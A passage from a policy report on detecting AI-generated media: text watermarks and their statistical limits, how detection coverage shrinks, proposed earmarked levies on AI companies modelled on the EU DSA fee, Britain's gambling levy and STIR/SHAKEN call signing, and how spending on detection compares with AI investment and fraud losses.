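A news site and a nonprofit ran this test without funding from either legislature. Indicator offers the detailed results only to its members, even though the detectors are a free public service. Regulators could repeat the test every few months for a small fraction of what the detectors cost. Without such checks, a company faces few consequences for building a poor detector.

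### Text watermarks

The European rule covers text, which is the hardest case, but California's doesn't. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models. Many users were upset, although Google already seemed to be doing something similar with its Gemini models, as Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes. Some critics claimed that watermarking makes AI writing worse, but experts rejected this, according to Uuk.

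OpenAI also watermarks text, and both companies restrict who can check for the watermark. The Code allows this, despite the duty to provide a free detector, because text watermarks are less reliable than those in pictures.

Length is the main reason. Suppose a secret key splits the tokens a model could choose at each step into two halves, and the watermark makes the model pick from the first half 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, unmarked text would have about 100 tokens from the first half and marked text about 120. But unmarked text would reach 120 by chance about three times in 1,000. In 1,000 tokens, the expected numbers are 500 and 600, and unmarked text would reach 600 by chance about once in seven billion times.

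If the provider allows at most one false alarm per million human-written texts, this detector would catch about 94% of watermarked texts that are 1,000 tokens long but only 3% of those that are 200 tokens long. Real watermarks differ in detail, but they all need enough text. A teacher who pasted in a single paragraph would usually learn nothing from the result, and might well take a negative as proof that the student wrote it.

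The Code therefore lets signatories limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as journalists, researchers and educational organisations. This resembles the tiered access that people concerned about the detection dilemma have proposed. The restriction must end once better methods become standard. In the meantime, a large newspaper should be able to prove that it qualifies, but a freelance reporter may find it harder. A parent or an employer has no right to check content.

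Even a correct detection result can mislead. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark also appears in text that the model only proofread, which the AI Act exempts from marking. A student who wrote an essay alone and then asked Claude to correct the spelling could hand in a marked essay. A professor who checked it would correctly learn that the text came out of Claude, but could wrongly conclude that Claude wrote the essay.

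A publisher can print an entirely AI-written article without a visible label if a person reviews it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The text may still contain the watermark, but ordinary readers can't check for it. The burden of marking therefore falls partly on people who used AI harmlessly, and readers get less help than they might expect.

Text watermarks also miss some AI writing even when nobody is trying to evade them. According to a commentary from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Anthropic's and Google's watermarks are likely to cover both too much and too little. Code is especially hard to watermark because changing a single character can break a program, so the model has few choices it can vary to create a hidden pattern.

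On 2 December, the day the grace period ended, the news site EUobserver reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. In the article, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Opening today's detectors to everyone would help people check long texts, but it would also produce many weak results for short ones.

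### How coverage shrinks

For a free detector to recognise an AI-made picture, the provider has to have marked it, the mark has to survive until someone checks it, and the person checking needs access to the right detector. The share of AI-made files that people can identify is therefore

coverage = m × s × d

where m is the share marked at source, s the share of those marks that survive, and d the share of surviving marks for which the user has a working detector. The shares below are invented.

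| | Marked at source | Mark survives | Detector available | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-made images now | 70% | 60% | 80% | 34% |
| If platforms keep the marks | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| If detectors also work together | 70% | 90% | 100% | 63% |
| Deliberately deceptive images now | 20% | 30% | 80% | 5% |

Together, the shares in the first row leave two-thirds of the images unidentified, although none of them is very low. Because the shares multiply, improving one raises coverage more when the others are high. For example, persuading one more company to mark its images does little good if platforms then delete the marks. On these figures, the two duties that begin in early 2027 could almost double coverage for ordinary AI images.

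They would help much less with deliberate fakes. Someone planning a fraud can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, or try to remove the mark. Perfect cooperation between detectors would raise the figure in the last row only from 5% to 6%. Harmful images are probably a small minority of all AI images, so a provider could truthfully report excellent coverage while its detector missed most of the files that newsrooms and banks worry about.

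Low coverage also makes a negative result of little use. Imagine that a newsroom receives 200 suspicious pictures, half of them AI-made, and that the detectors never flag a real one. With 34% coverage, the detectors identify 34 fakes and miss 66, so each of the 166 pictures that pass still has a 40% chance of being AI-made. With 5% coverage the chance is 49%, compared with 50% before the check. The newsroom would still need a forensic detector or an experienced investigator for the pictures that passed.

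### The missing duty to find unmarked fakes

Providers have little reason to fund detectors for unmarked files. The Code makes forensic detection optional, and California's act doesn't require it. Even a signatory to the Code that offers forensic detection has to look only for files from its own system or model that have lost their marks. A better forensic detector would mostly help other people identify fakes made by other companies' systems, while the provider would get complaints from photographers whose real pictures it flagged. The main distortion from requiring work from providers instead of money is that the laws reward them for recognising the files that are easiest for them to recognise.

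Paul Friedl argues in Verfassungsblog that the Code abandons forensic detection too early, since it may be the only way to identify AI-generated files that carry no mark. Friedl thinks large providers could help build it because they know more than anyone about the telltale signs of their own output. He concedes that current tools are unreliable and that the duty might fit better with the platforms that spread the files, which is closer to India's approach. China's rules extend marking and labelling duties to platforms and users as well as providers.

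Friedl's deeper objection is that Article 50(2) treats detection as one technical problem. A scam call, a forged campaign speech and a feed full of worthless AI pictures need different responses from different organisations, but the rule gives providers the same task in every case. The Code has only an optional task force, whereas Friedl would prefer a permanent forum, led by a regulator, in which providers, platforms, researchers and public bodies would have to take part. The forum would regularly revisit questions such as who should have access to which detectors.

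The forum would be better at directing effort towards the worst harms, but a provider could attend every meeting and still spend nothing on detecting unmarked fakes. The forum would need either a budget or the power to assign work.

The case for the Code is strongest for the large amount of AI content whose makers don't mean to deceive anyone. Most people who share an AI picture won't bother to remove its marks, so platforms can use them to label the picture automatically. A match with a good watermark is also much stronger evidence than a high score from a forensic detector. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Code leaves forensic detection optional because the technology isn't yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards. Requiring it now could show millions of unreliable scores to people who don't know how to interpret them.

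Duties to provide a free detector also suit watermarking better than forensic detection, because the yearly cost is more predictable. A forensic detector can become outdated whenever any company releases a new generator, but a watermark detector needs to change only when its own provider chooses to change the watermark. A company can therefore reasonably treat the detector as a cost of selling its generator.

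Bontcheva and colleagues also made the Code easy to make stricter. Signatories must test their detectors under realistic conditions before launch and regularly afterwards, but they can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The European Commission will review the Code at least every two years. If a public benchmark appeared, a later version could require a minimum score on it. A company whose detector misses its own images would then find it harder to comply.

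Regulators could help forensic detection by requiring providers to supply samples for the kind of collection Cooke proposed. Providers wouldn't have to build anything new, and supplying several thousand samples from each new generator, ideally before its release, would cost them almost nothing. The Code encourages signatories to contribute to such shared collections but doesn't require it, and California's act doesn't mention them.

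## Cash levies on AI companies: proposals and existing models

Cash from AI companies could pay for work that the duties in California and the EU don't cover, such as forensic detectors for unmarked fakes, new test collections, or a helpline for small newsrooms with suspicious recordings. A government could raise the money with an earmarked levy, a compulsory charge whose revenue it may spend only on a stated purpose.

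### Three purposes

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm by putting a price on it, to share AI's gains and costs more evenly, and to pay for oversight. The purpose affects how high the tax should be and what it should apply to.

The theory of corrective taxes goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that prices leave out costs that fall on outsiders. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke makes too much of it. Pigou's remedy is a tax on each unit equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people. With that tax in place, production stops at the quantity q where

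MB(q) = MC(q) + MEC(q)

MB is the buyer's benefit from one more unit, MC is the producer's cost of making it, and MEC is the marginal external cost, which outsiders bear.

Suppose an image generator charges 4 cents a picture, and one picture in 10,000 deceives somebody, costing newsrooms, platforms and victims $50. Pigou's tax would be the average external cost, half a cent per picture. A fraudster who expects to make $1,000 from a fake won't mind paying 4.5 cents for it instead of 4. The people who made the other 9,999 pictures pay the tax too, and some of them will make fewer harmless pictures because of it. The tax works well for pollution when each tonne does roughly the same damage, but nearly all the harm from AI images comes from a few of them, and the tax is the same on every picture.

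A corrective charge makes more sense when it targets something the provider controls, such as the quality of its watermark detector. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on public benchmarks. Suppose a provider owes $10 million a year but pays only half if an independent test finds that its detector recognises 90% of its images in circulation. The hypothetical provider in the previous section had little reason to spend an extra $2 million on a better detector. With this discount, it would save $5 million in tax, for a net gain of $3 million. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may satisfy such a test without reducing the underlying risk, so the regulator would have to keep the test files secret and replace them often.

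A different aim is to share the gains and costs of AI, usually by helping people who lose work to AI or whose electricity bills rise because of a nearby data centre. This aim has little to do with detection, although it would cover a fund for fraud victims.

A levy that pays for oversight or tools is the easiest to design, because the rate only has to cover their cost and nobody has to estimate the harm from an average picture. Precedents include the fees that tobacco companies pay to help fund their regulation by America's Food and Drug Administration. The alternative is to ask legislators for money every year. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress gave NIST, the American measurement agency, at least $55 million for AI research in its 2026 budget, a sum that a later Congress could cut.

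### American proposals

Most American proposals aim to share the gains and costs of AI. Faivre and Cen list several from 2026 or shortly before. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would spend contributions from technology firms on workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose staff commented on Faivre and Cen's paper, has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a fund to distribute the gains from owning AI capital.

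Virginia has gone furthest. Its lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

As Faivre and Cen describe them, none of these plans sets money aside for detecting AI-made media or recording where files come from. This is not very surprising, because workers who lose their jobs and households with higher power bills know what they have lost and can complain to a senator, while the harm from fakes is spread thinly over people who may not know they were deceived.

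A levy for detection could be easier to pass than a new legal duty. Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

### What to charge

The tax base is what a government measures to work out how much each company owes. The main options for an AI levy's tax base all have weaknesses.

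| Base | Main attraction | How companies could avoid it | Connection to fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI | Companies already keep accounts | Book the income under another product, or give the model away | Weak |
| Computing | Rises with the scale of AI work | Use their own data centres, if the levy covers only rented ones, or move abroad | Weak |
| Outputs, such as tokens or images | The levy can apply where the customer is | Run models internally instead of buying access | Closer, but nearly all outputs are harmless |
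| Electricity | Meters already record it | Move the data centre | Almost none |

Electricity use is the easiest basis for a levy to measure, but a meter can't separate AI from a data centre's other work. Faivre and Cen also point out that a charge on each token would miss most of the computing used to train a model, and would give large customers a reason to build their own models.

*Position* (2026) favours taxing tokens where the customer is, because companies can't avoid the tax by moving their computers to a low-tax country. If the customer is in Argentina, Argentina gets the money, even if it has no AI company of its own. But token prices vary widely, so users of cheap models would pay by far the highest rate under a flat tax per token. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would add 50% to the price of a model that charges 20 cents per million, but only 1% to that of a model that charges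 $10.

A levy set as a percentage of revenue avoids that problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares several tax bases in an economic model and finds that a tax on AI revenue, or on unusually high profits, captures more of the gains from AI than a token tax or a robot tax. In the model, the tax can also reduce the supply of AI. The paper simulates taxes large enough to replace lost wages, so its results are only loosely relevant to a small levy for detection. Revenue is also a practical base because auditors already check it.

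Someone still has to decide which revenue counts as AI revenue. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the company could argue that the assistant accounts for $1 of the price. One option Faivre and Cen raise is to tax whatever companies market as AI, which would at least make companies more careful about using the label.

### Raising $100 million a year

If AI providers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a government could raise $100 million a year for detection with a 0.1% levy on that revenue.

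The government will probably want to spare small companies. If ten large providers earn $80 billion and hundreds of small ones earn the other $20 billion, exempting the small ones raises the rate to 0.125%. But if only companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, a company that grows from $499 million to $500 million would owe $625,000, and may prefer to split in two. The government could avoid this by exempting the first $500 million of every company's revenue. The ten large providers would then have a combined $75 billion of taxable revenue, and the rate would be 0.133%.

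Freely downloadable models are harder to cover because giving a model away produces no sales to tax, however many fakes people make with it. If customers moved $10 billion of business to free models, the original levy would need a rate of 0.111% to raise the same sum. It would also miss the systems that a careful forger is most likely to choose. A government could charge cloud companies for the computing that customers use to run these models, but that charge would not reach people who run them at home.

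Whoever sends the money to the government may recover it from someone else. Economists call the final distribution of the burden its incidence. In a competitive market, buyers bear approximately this share of a small tax:

buyers' share = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which supply rises when the price goes up by 1%, and d is the percentage by which demand falls. If s is 3 and d is 1, buyers bear 75% of the tax, or $75 million of the $100 million. Customers who can't easily do without AI have a low d, so they bear a larger share. Even if providers passed on the whole 0.1%, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by just 2 cents.

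Almost everyone who pays a two-cent levy will have done nothing wrong, but the charge is too small to stop them from using AI. That is a good answer to the complaint that the levy taxes harmless use. Because the charge won't stop fraudsters either, a government shouldn't expect it to reduce misuse, but can justify it on the principle that polluters should pay, since the industry's products create the need for checks.

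### The EU's supervisory fee

The EU already charges technology companies for oversight. The Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires the European Commission to supervise the largest platforms and search engines, and their owners pay an annual fee for each designated service, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The fee funds supervision, not tools that the public can use.

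The Commission divides its costs according to the number of users, subject to a cap based on profit. Leaving aside adjustments, a company's fee is the smaller of

C × u / U  and  0.0005 × N

where C is the Commission's cost, u the number of people who use the company's services each month, U the total for all the companies, and N the company's worldwide net income in the previous year. If the cap reduces one company's fee, the others make up the difference.

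Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok win EU legal battle over Digital Services Act fee* (2025) reports that each company's fee equalled 0.05% of its net income. Meta's net income was about $23.2 billion in 2022, the year before the first fee, and 0.05% of that is about $11.6 million.

The cap can produce odd results. In this invented example, the Commission needs €50 million from three companies.

| Company | Monthly users | Share by users | Net income | Cap | Fee |
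|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | €30 million | €40 billion | €20 million | €20 million |
| B | 150 million | €15 million | A loss | €0 | €0 |
| C | 50 million | €5 million | €80 billion | €40 million | €30 million |

In Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*, a Meta spokesperson objected that companies that lose money pay nothing, even if they have many users and need a lot of supervision. A company with a tenth of the users could therefore pay 60% of the bill. The problem would be worse for an AI levy, because a young AI company can have billions in revenue and still lose money. A cap based on revenue would avoid this.

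Meta and TikTok successfully challenged their 2023 fees on procedural grounds in September 2025. The Commission had counted users with data from outside companies and described this method in an annex to each company's decision. The EU's General Court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee calculation and belonged in a delegated act, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament and the member governments can block.

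The companies did not get their money back at once, because the court kept the fees in force for another 12 months so that the Commission could correct the rules (Law Society of Ireland, *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*, 2025). The court also left open whether the outside data were a fair way to count users, according to *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025). A levy on AI outputs would invite the same kind of lawsuit, since companies could argue for years about what counts as one image or one user. Legislators could prevent some of these disputes by writing the counting method into the law from the start.

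### Britain's gambling levy

Gambling companies in Britain used to contribute voluntarily to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. In April 2025 the government replaced these contributions with a compulsory levy. Each company now pays a percentage of its gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus what they win back.

CMS's *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* lists the rates. Online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops 0.5%, and bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers 0.2%. Most others, including charity lotteries, pay 0.1%, while the National Lottery pays nothing. An AI levy could likewise charge a higher rate for voice cloning than for software that summarises contracts, though companies would then argue about which category they belonged in.

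The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025). CMS's article had given a forecast of £90 million to £100 million a year by 2027. Focus Gaming News' *New data shows 7.3 per cent rise in British gambling yield* puts the industry's yield at £16.8 billion in the year to March 2025, so the levy averaged about 0.7% of yield. Online casinos, betting and bingo accounted for £7.8 billion of that yield and, at a rate of 1.1%, would owe about £86 million, more than 70% of the amount raised.

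The UK gambling levy is simple to collect because gambling companies need a licence. A company that doesn't pay can lose its licence, as Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September* notes. AI providers generally don't need a licence to operate, so a government would have to rely on its tax authority to collect a levy from them.

The government presents the levy as a source of independent funding. The levy removes the donor influence that can come with voluntary gifts, because a casino owes the same amount whatever the researchers find. Public bodies now decide who gets the money. Half goes to treatment through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments, 30% to prevention, and 20% to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

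The money is less independent of ministers. The Gambling Commission, which collects the funds, says the culture department sets the rates and gives "strategic direction" on distributing them. It is also too early to say whether the levy has reduced harm. The December 2025 statement mostly describes plans, including a research centre due to launch in April 2026.

The British levy is probably the most useful model for detection. It pays for services as well as supervision, with part of the money going to research and part to people who need help now. Dividing $100 million in a similar way would provide $20 million for new detection methods and $80 million for test collections, retraining and help for newsrooms.

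### Signed phone calls

American telephone companies pay for a system that closely resembles signed metadata. Fraudsters often display a false number so that a call seems to come from a bank or a neighbour. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, the phone company where a call begins signs it with a digital certificate. It also gives the call a grade, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) calls an attestation. Grade A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, while B and C indicate less confidence. The company that receives the call checks the signature and can use it to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

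A 2019 law made signing compulsory, but the industry governs the system and pays for that governance. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), a board of telecommunications companies, sets the rules for obtaining certificates and charges every participating company a fee. For 2026 the fee is 0.002705% of revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500, according to STI-GA's *Policy Decision 005* (2025).

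The fee stops rising once a company's revenue reaches about $3.6 billion. A company with $1 million in revenue pays 0.045% of it, while one with $50 billion pays about 0.0002%, a rate about 230 times lower. Most small companies can still afford the minimum fee, though 99 participants lost their access in 2025 for not paying, and 40 of them later paid and returned (STI-GA (2026)). These fees cover only governance. Each phone company also pays for its own certificates, software and network upgrades, which probably account for most of the expense.

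In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share yet, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and takes its figures from its customers, so other networks may differ. TNS (2025) found that 84% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in early 2025, and that smaller carriers signed a far lower share. Signatures work only on internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment loses its signature, much as a photograph loses its metadata when posted on social media.

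A lasting effect on scam calls is hard to find. According to *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), which uses counts from the call-blocking company YouMail, Americans received an average of 2.14 billion scam and telemarketing calls a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than in 2019, before the law passed. The number has since fallen. It was 2.13 billion in July 2026 (ConsumerAffairs, *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July*, 2026), almost exactly the 2024 average.

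Complaints about false caller numbers, the problem that signing was meant to solve, give a more favourable picture. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, counted 57,075 of them in 2021 and 29,180 in 2024, a fall of 49% (*Report to Congress on Robocalls*, 2025). Complaints in the category that covers recorded and automatically dialled calls fell by only 28%. This is what one would expect if signatures made false numbers harder to use and fraudsters switched to real ones. But people may also have tired of complaining, and the trend may not last, since national complaints about unwanted calls rose by about 26% in 2025 (Gephardt, *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*, 2026).

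Fraudsters can also get their calls signed. TransNexus found that the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave 71% of their calls an A. The grades are still informative on average, since 1.6% of all A-grade calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. But a signature shows only which company vouched for a call, and some companies will vouch for anyone who pays. The same could happen with C2PA if careless software makers obtained certificates.

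### Tying the money to a purpose

A government could collect $100 million from AI companies and spend it on roads unless the levy is earmarked. Earmarking lets a detection programme hire permanent staff and plan its retraining several years ahead, which neither TrueMedia.org nor DARPA's contractors could do.

The drawback of a fixed-percentage levy is that funding rises and falls with the industry's revenue. If AI revenue doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million whether or not the cost of detectors had also doubled. If revenue instead fell by 40%, the programme would lose $40 million, but its work would hardly shrink because people could keep making fakes with existing generators. Britain's gambling levy has the same weakness, since success in reducing gambling also reduces the money for treatment.

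The government could instead set the budget first and adjust the levy rate each year to cover it, as the European Commission and STI-GA do in different ways. Companies' bills would then be less predictable and the programme would have less reason to economise, so its budget would need a ceiling. A reserve worth one year's spending would also help.

Earmarking a levy doesn't guarantee that total spending rises. If NIST received $20 million from a levy, Congress could cut NIST's ordinary budget by $20 million and use the savings elsewhere. Legislators can restrict what the levy money pays for, but it is much harder for them to stop a later legislature from cutting other funding.

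### Who controls the spending

Companies that pay a levy have a strong interest in how it works, while most of the many people it protects don't follow it closely. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to lobby for narrow definitions and generous exemptions. After the law passes, they can also try to influence the body that spends the money. Economists call it capture when such a body comes to serve the industry rather than the public.

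The phone industry is a mild example. STI-GA's board has 12 seats, including one each for AT&T, Comcast and Google. Small cable, wireless and rural phone companies are also represented, but consumers are not. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that the board vet phone companies more strictly and act faster against those that misuse certificates. The board objected to most of this in *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026). It opposed accepting anonymous complaints, suspending a company immediately on evidence of egregious conduct, and adding conflict-of-interest rules for the organisations that issue certificates.

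Some of the board's reasons are good, but they are arguments for giving the job to someone else. A board of competitors that can disconnect a rival might abuse that power, and anonymous complaints would make abuse easier. The board also points out that the FCC lets companies into its own robocall database without vetting them. The board's reasons also show the limits of what an industry board will do with industry money, since tougher enforcement would raise the fees of the companies it represents and expose them to lawsuits.

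A detection fund run by AI providers would have similar problems, because the providers would probably rather pay for tools that read their own watermarks than for a public ranking of whose fakes are hardest to detect. A public body could publish that ranking, but it would be vulnerable to political interference. The US government cancelled misinformation grants in 2025, and it could have frozen levy money for similar research.

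Britain's arrangement reduces both risks somewhat by dividing the money among several public bodies. A detection levy could do the same, with separate shares for a research council, a measurement agency and an independent fund for newsrooms. AI companies could supply samples and technical advice without voting on grants. The law would also need to require each body to publish what it paid for and how well the resulting detectors performed, including their false-positive rates.

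## How spending on defences compares with spending on generative AI

The $100 million a year in the levy example would be a tiny expense for the largest companies paying it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at as much as $828 billion, about 8,000 times the levy. Society may well spend too little on detection, but this comparison alone can't show whether it does.

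### The published figures

The $828 billion comes from earnings releases and calls and includes data centres, chips and other infrastructure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, leaves out SpaceX. By his count, the other four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the year.

Only part of this pays for generative AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and its customers also use the machines for ordinary websites and databases. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI but also builds rockets. Much of the equipment will also last for years. Google assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and between seven and 40 years for its data centres.

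Venture funding for generative AI is just as hard to separate from funding for other AI, because the AI figures here include areas such as driverless cars and drug discovery. AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in American start-ups in the first three quarters of 2026, or about $427 billion, according to Dominguez's *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (2026). The worldwide total for all sectors was $698.3 billion, twice as much as a year earlier (Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026)). AI's worldwide share in the third quarter was almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses data from Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding.

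The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress* reports that private investment in AI worldwide was $344.7 billion in 2025, citing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The survey also puts Google's 2025 capital spending at more than $150 billion. That looks too high, because Fitzgerald's growth rates imply only about $24 billion for the third quarter.

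Nobody appears to publish a total for detection and provenance, but individual announcements and price lists give a rough one.

| Spending | Period | Amount | What it includes | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five technology companies | 2026, planned | Up to $828 billion | All infrastructure, for AI and other uses | The companies; total by Quiroz-Gutierrez |
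| Capital spending by four of them | January to September 2026 | Over $515 billion | The same, without SpaceX | The companies; total by Fitzgerald |
| Venture funding for American AI companies | January to September 2026 | About $427 billion | All AI | Calculated from Dominguez |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $344.7 billion | All AI, worldwide | Stanford HAI, quoted by The AI Track |
| Venture rounds for Modulate, Pangram and Veridox | 2026 | $40.5 million | Voice security, text detection and insurance fraud | The companies |
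| Venture rounds for GetReal, Resemble and five European companies | 2025 | $30.5 million plus €18–42 million | Resemble's round also funds voice generation | The companies; European range from Biometric Update's figures |
| BitMind's token payments | Yearly rate, December 2026 | About $6 million | Miners, validators and the subnet's owner | Calculated from the token's price |
| Donations to ROOST | Yearly average over four years | About $7 million | Safety software that doesn't detect AI media | ROOST |
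| The Pentagon's contract with Hive | Yearly average over two years | $1.2 million | One detector for intelligence agencies | The US government |
| C2PA's dues | 2026 | Up to $0.5 million | Members' fees at the full rate | Calculated from C2PA's price list |

The 2026 amounts for detection and provenance add up to about $55 million, or $1 for every $15,000 of the five companies' capital spending. Some of that money has little to do with detecting fakes. Modulate also looks for abuse in game chats, and ROOST is included only because its software helps platforms deal with what a detector flags.

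The $55 million is a lower bound, because it leaves out much more than it wrongly includes. AI providers publish almost nothing about what they spend on watermarks and detectors. Banks don't publish what they pay for subscriptions, and KPMG didn't disclose the price of its stake in Reality Defender. A full count would also need every research grant in Europe, Asia and America.

If each of the five companies spent an undisclosed $100 million a year on this work, the total would be ten times larger, at $555 million. If their equipment lasts six years and their capital spending is spread over that period, it falls to $138 billion a year. Under both assumptions, defences would still get only 0.4% as much as infrastructure. The gap is large under any plausible assumptions, but the estimate of its size could easily be off by a factor of 60.

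### Why market forecasts disagree

Sales forecasts cover customers' payments, which are also spending on detection, but vendors' and consultants' forecasts vary widely, mainly because they count different things. One forecaster may include only software that detects deepfakes, while another adds identity checks, watermarking and staff training. If a bank buys a fraud prevention package in which deepfake detection is one of 20 features, the forecaster has to decide whether to count the whole contract or a twentieth of it.

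Spending estimates depend as much on the price assumed as on the definition used. The headline forecast in Singal's article is nearly 5.5 billion voice checks a year by 2028. At one cent each, about what BitMind charges, those checks would bring in about $55 million a year. At Reality Defender's list prices of 21 to 40 cents, the total would be between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion. A bank buying millions of checks would presumably negotiate a discount, but the size of such discounts isn't public.

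Small differences in growth rates also compound. A $500 million market growing at 42% a year, the estimate cited by DCVC, an investor in Reality Defender, would reach $2.9 billion in five years, while one growing at 25% would reach $1.5 billion. With so few years of sales data, one large contract could change the estimated growth rate by those 17 percentage points.

These forecasts usually come from people who benefit from high numbers. Start-ups use them to attract investors, investors use them to justify the price they paid, and consultancies sell the reports to both. Billed revenue would be far better evidence, but most detection companies are private and don't release it.

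### What a small ratio leaves out

A town that spends $100 million on new houses and $100,000 on smoke alarms may be spending enough on alarms. Whether it should buy more depends on how many rooms lack one, not on what the houses cost.

Dividing spending on detection by spending on AI data centres compares defences with an investment that is mostly unrelated to the harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it does, and spending on detection stays the same, the ratio will fall by about a sixth, even if fraudsters make no more fakes than before. Most of what the data centres produce is harmless or useful. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it.

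Another dollar spent on detection is justified if it would prevent more than a dollar of harm, and more harm than the same dollar would prevent elsewhere. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, credits an operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Although this is the FBI's estimate of its own success, a government with $50 million to spend on fraud should compare funding a new detector with funding more such operations.

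### A break-even test

A programme pays for itself when

share of losses it must prevent = yearly cost / yearly losses

A $50 million programme therefore breaks even if it cuts $5 billion of losses by 1%. In 2025, Americans reported about that much in losses to the FBI from two crimes that rely on impersonation. They reported losing $3.0 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, and $2.1 billion to tech support fraud, in which the criminal poses as someone from a customer service department. Reported losses from all internet crime were about $20.9 billion.

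| Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | Amount | Cut needed to cover $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | 0.24% |
| Business email compromise and tech support fraud | $5.2 billion | 0.97% |
| All complaints with an AI connection | $893 million | 5.6% |
| Business email compromise with AI, plus calls imitating a relative in distress | $35 million | Impossible |

The choice of row changes the answer completely. A 1% cut sounds easy, but most of the $5.2 billion probably involved ordinary emails and phone calls with no synthetic media for a detector to find. The programme can save money only where a fake was used, a detector checked it, the detector flagged it, and somebody acted on the warning in time:

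losses prevented = L × a × r × c × w

L is total losses, a is the share that depended on AI-made media, r is the share of those fakes that reached a detector, c is the share it caught, and w is the share of warnings that stopped a payment. If L is $5.2 billion and we use invented shares of 10% for a, 20% for r, 70% for c and 50% for w, the programme would prevent about $36 million in losses and lose money. If twice as many of the fakes reached a detector, it would prevent about $73 million and make a profit. Raising the detector's catch rate from 70% to 100% instead would prevent only $52 million, so on these numbers the programme should spend its next dollar on getting the detector into more call centres.

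Some of the savings would also disappear as criminals adapted. American phone companies' experience with signed calls suggests that fraudsters who can't use one trick switch to another.

### How little anyone knows about the losses

The FBI's $893 million comes from 22,364 complaints, about 2% of those it received in 2025. It includes every use of AI, and media that a detector could examine may account for only a small part. Investment scams make up $632 million. Scammers use chatbots to run thousands of personalised conversations at once, and some also show victims AI-made videos of celebrities or chief executives. A video detector could help with the videos but not the chats, and the FBI doesn't report losses from the two separately.

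Victims may not know whether a scam used AI. The FBI says investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total and takes this as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the difference between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't prove it, since many of the scams may have used no AI. Some victims could also blame AI for a call in which a person faked the voice.

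Undercounting is still likely to be serious. In early 2024, news reports described a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. That loss, outside the United States, was nearly as large as all the losses from AI-related business email compromise that American companies reported to the FBI in 2025. A few unreported cases of that size could double the annual figure.

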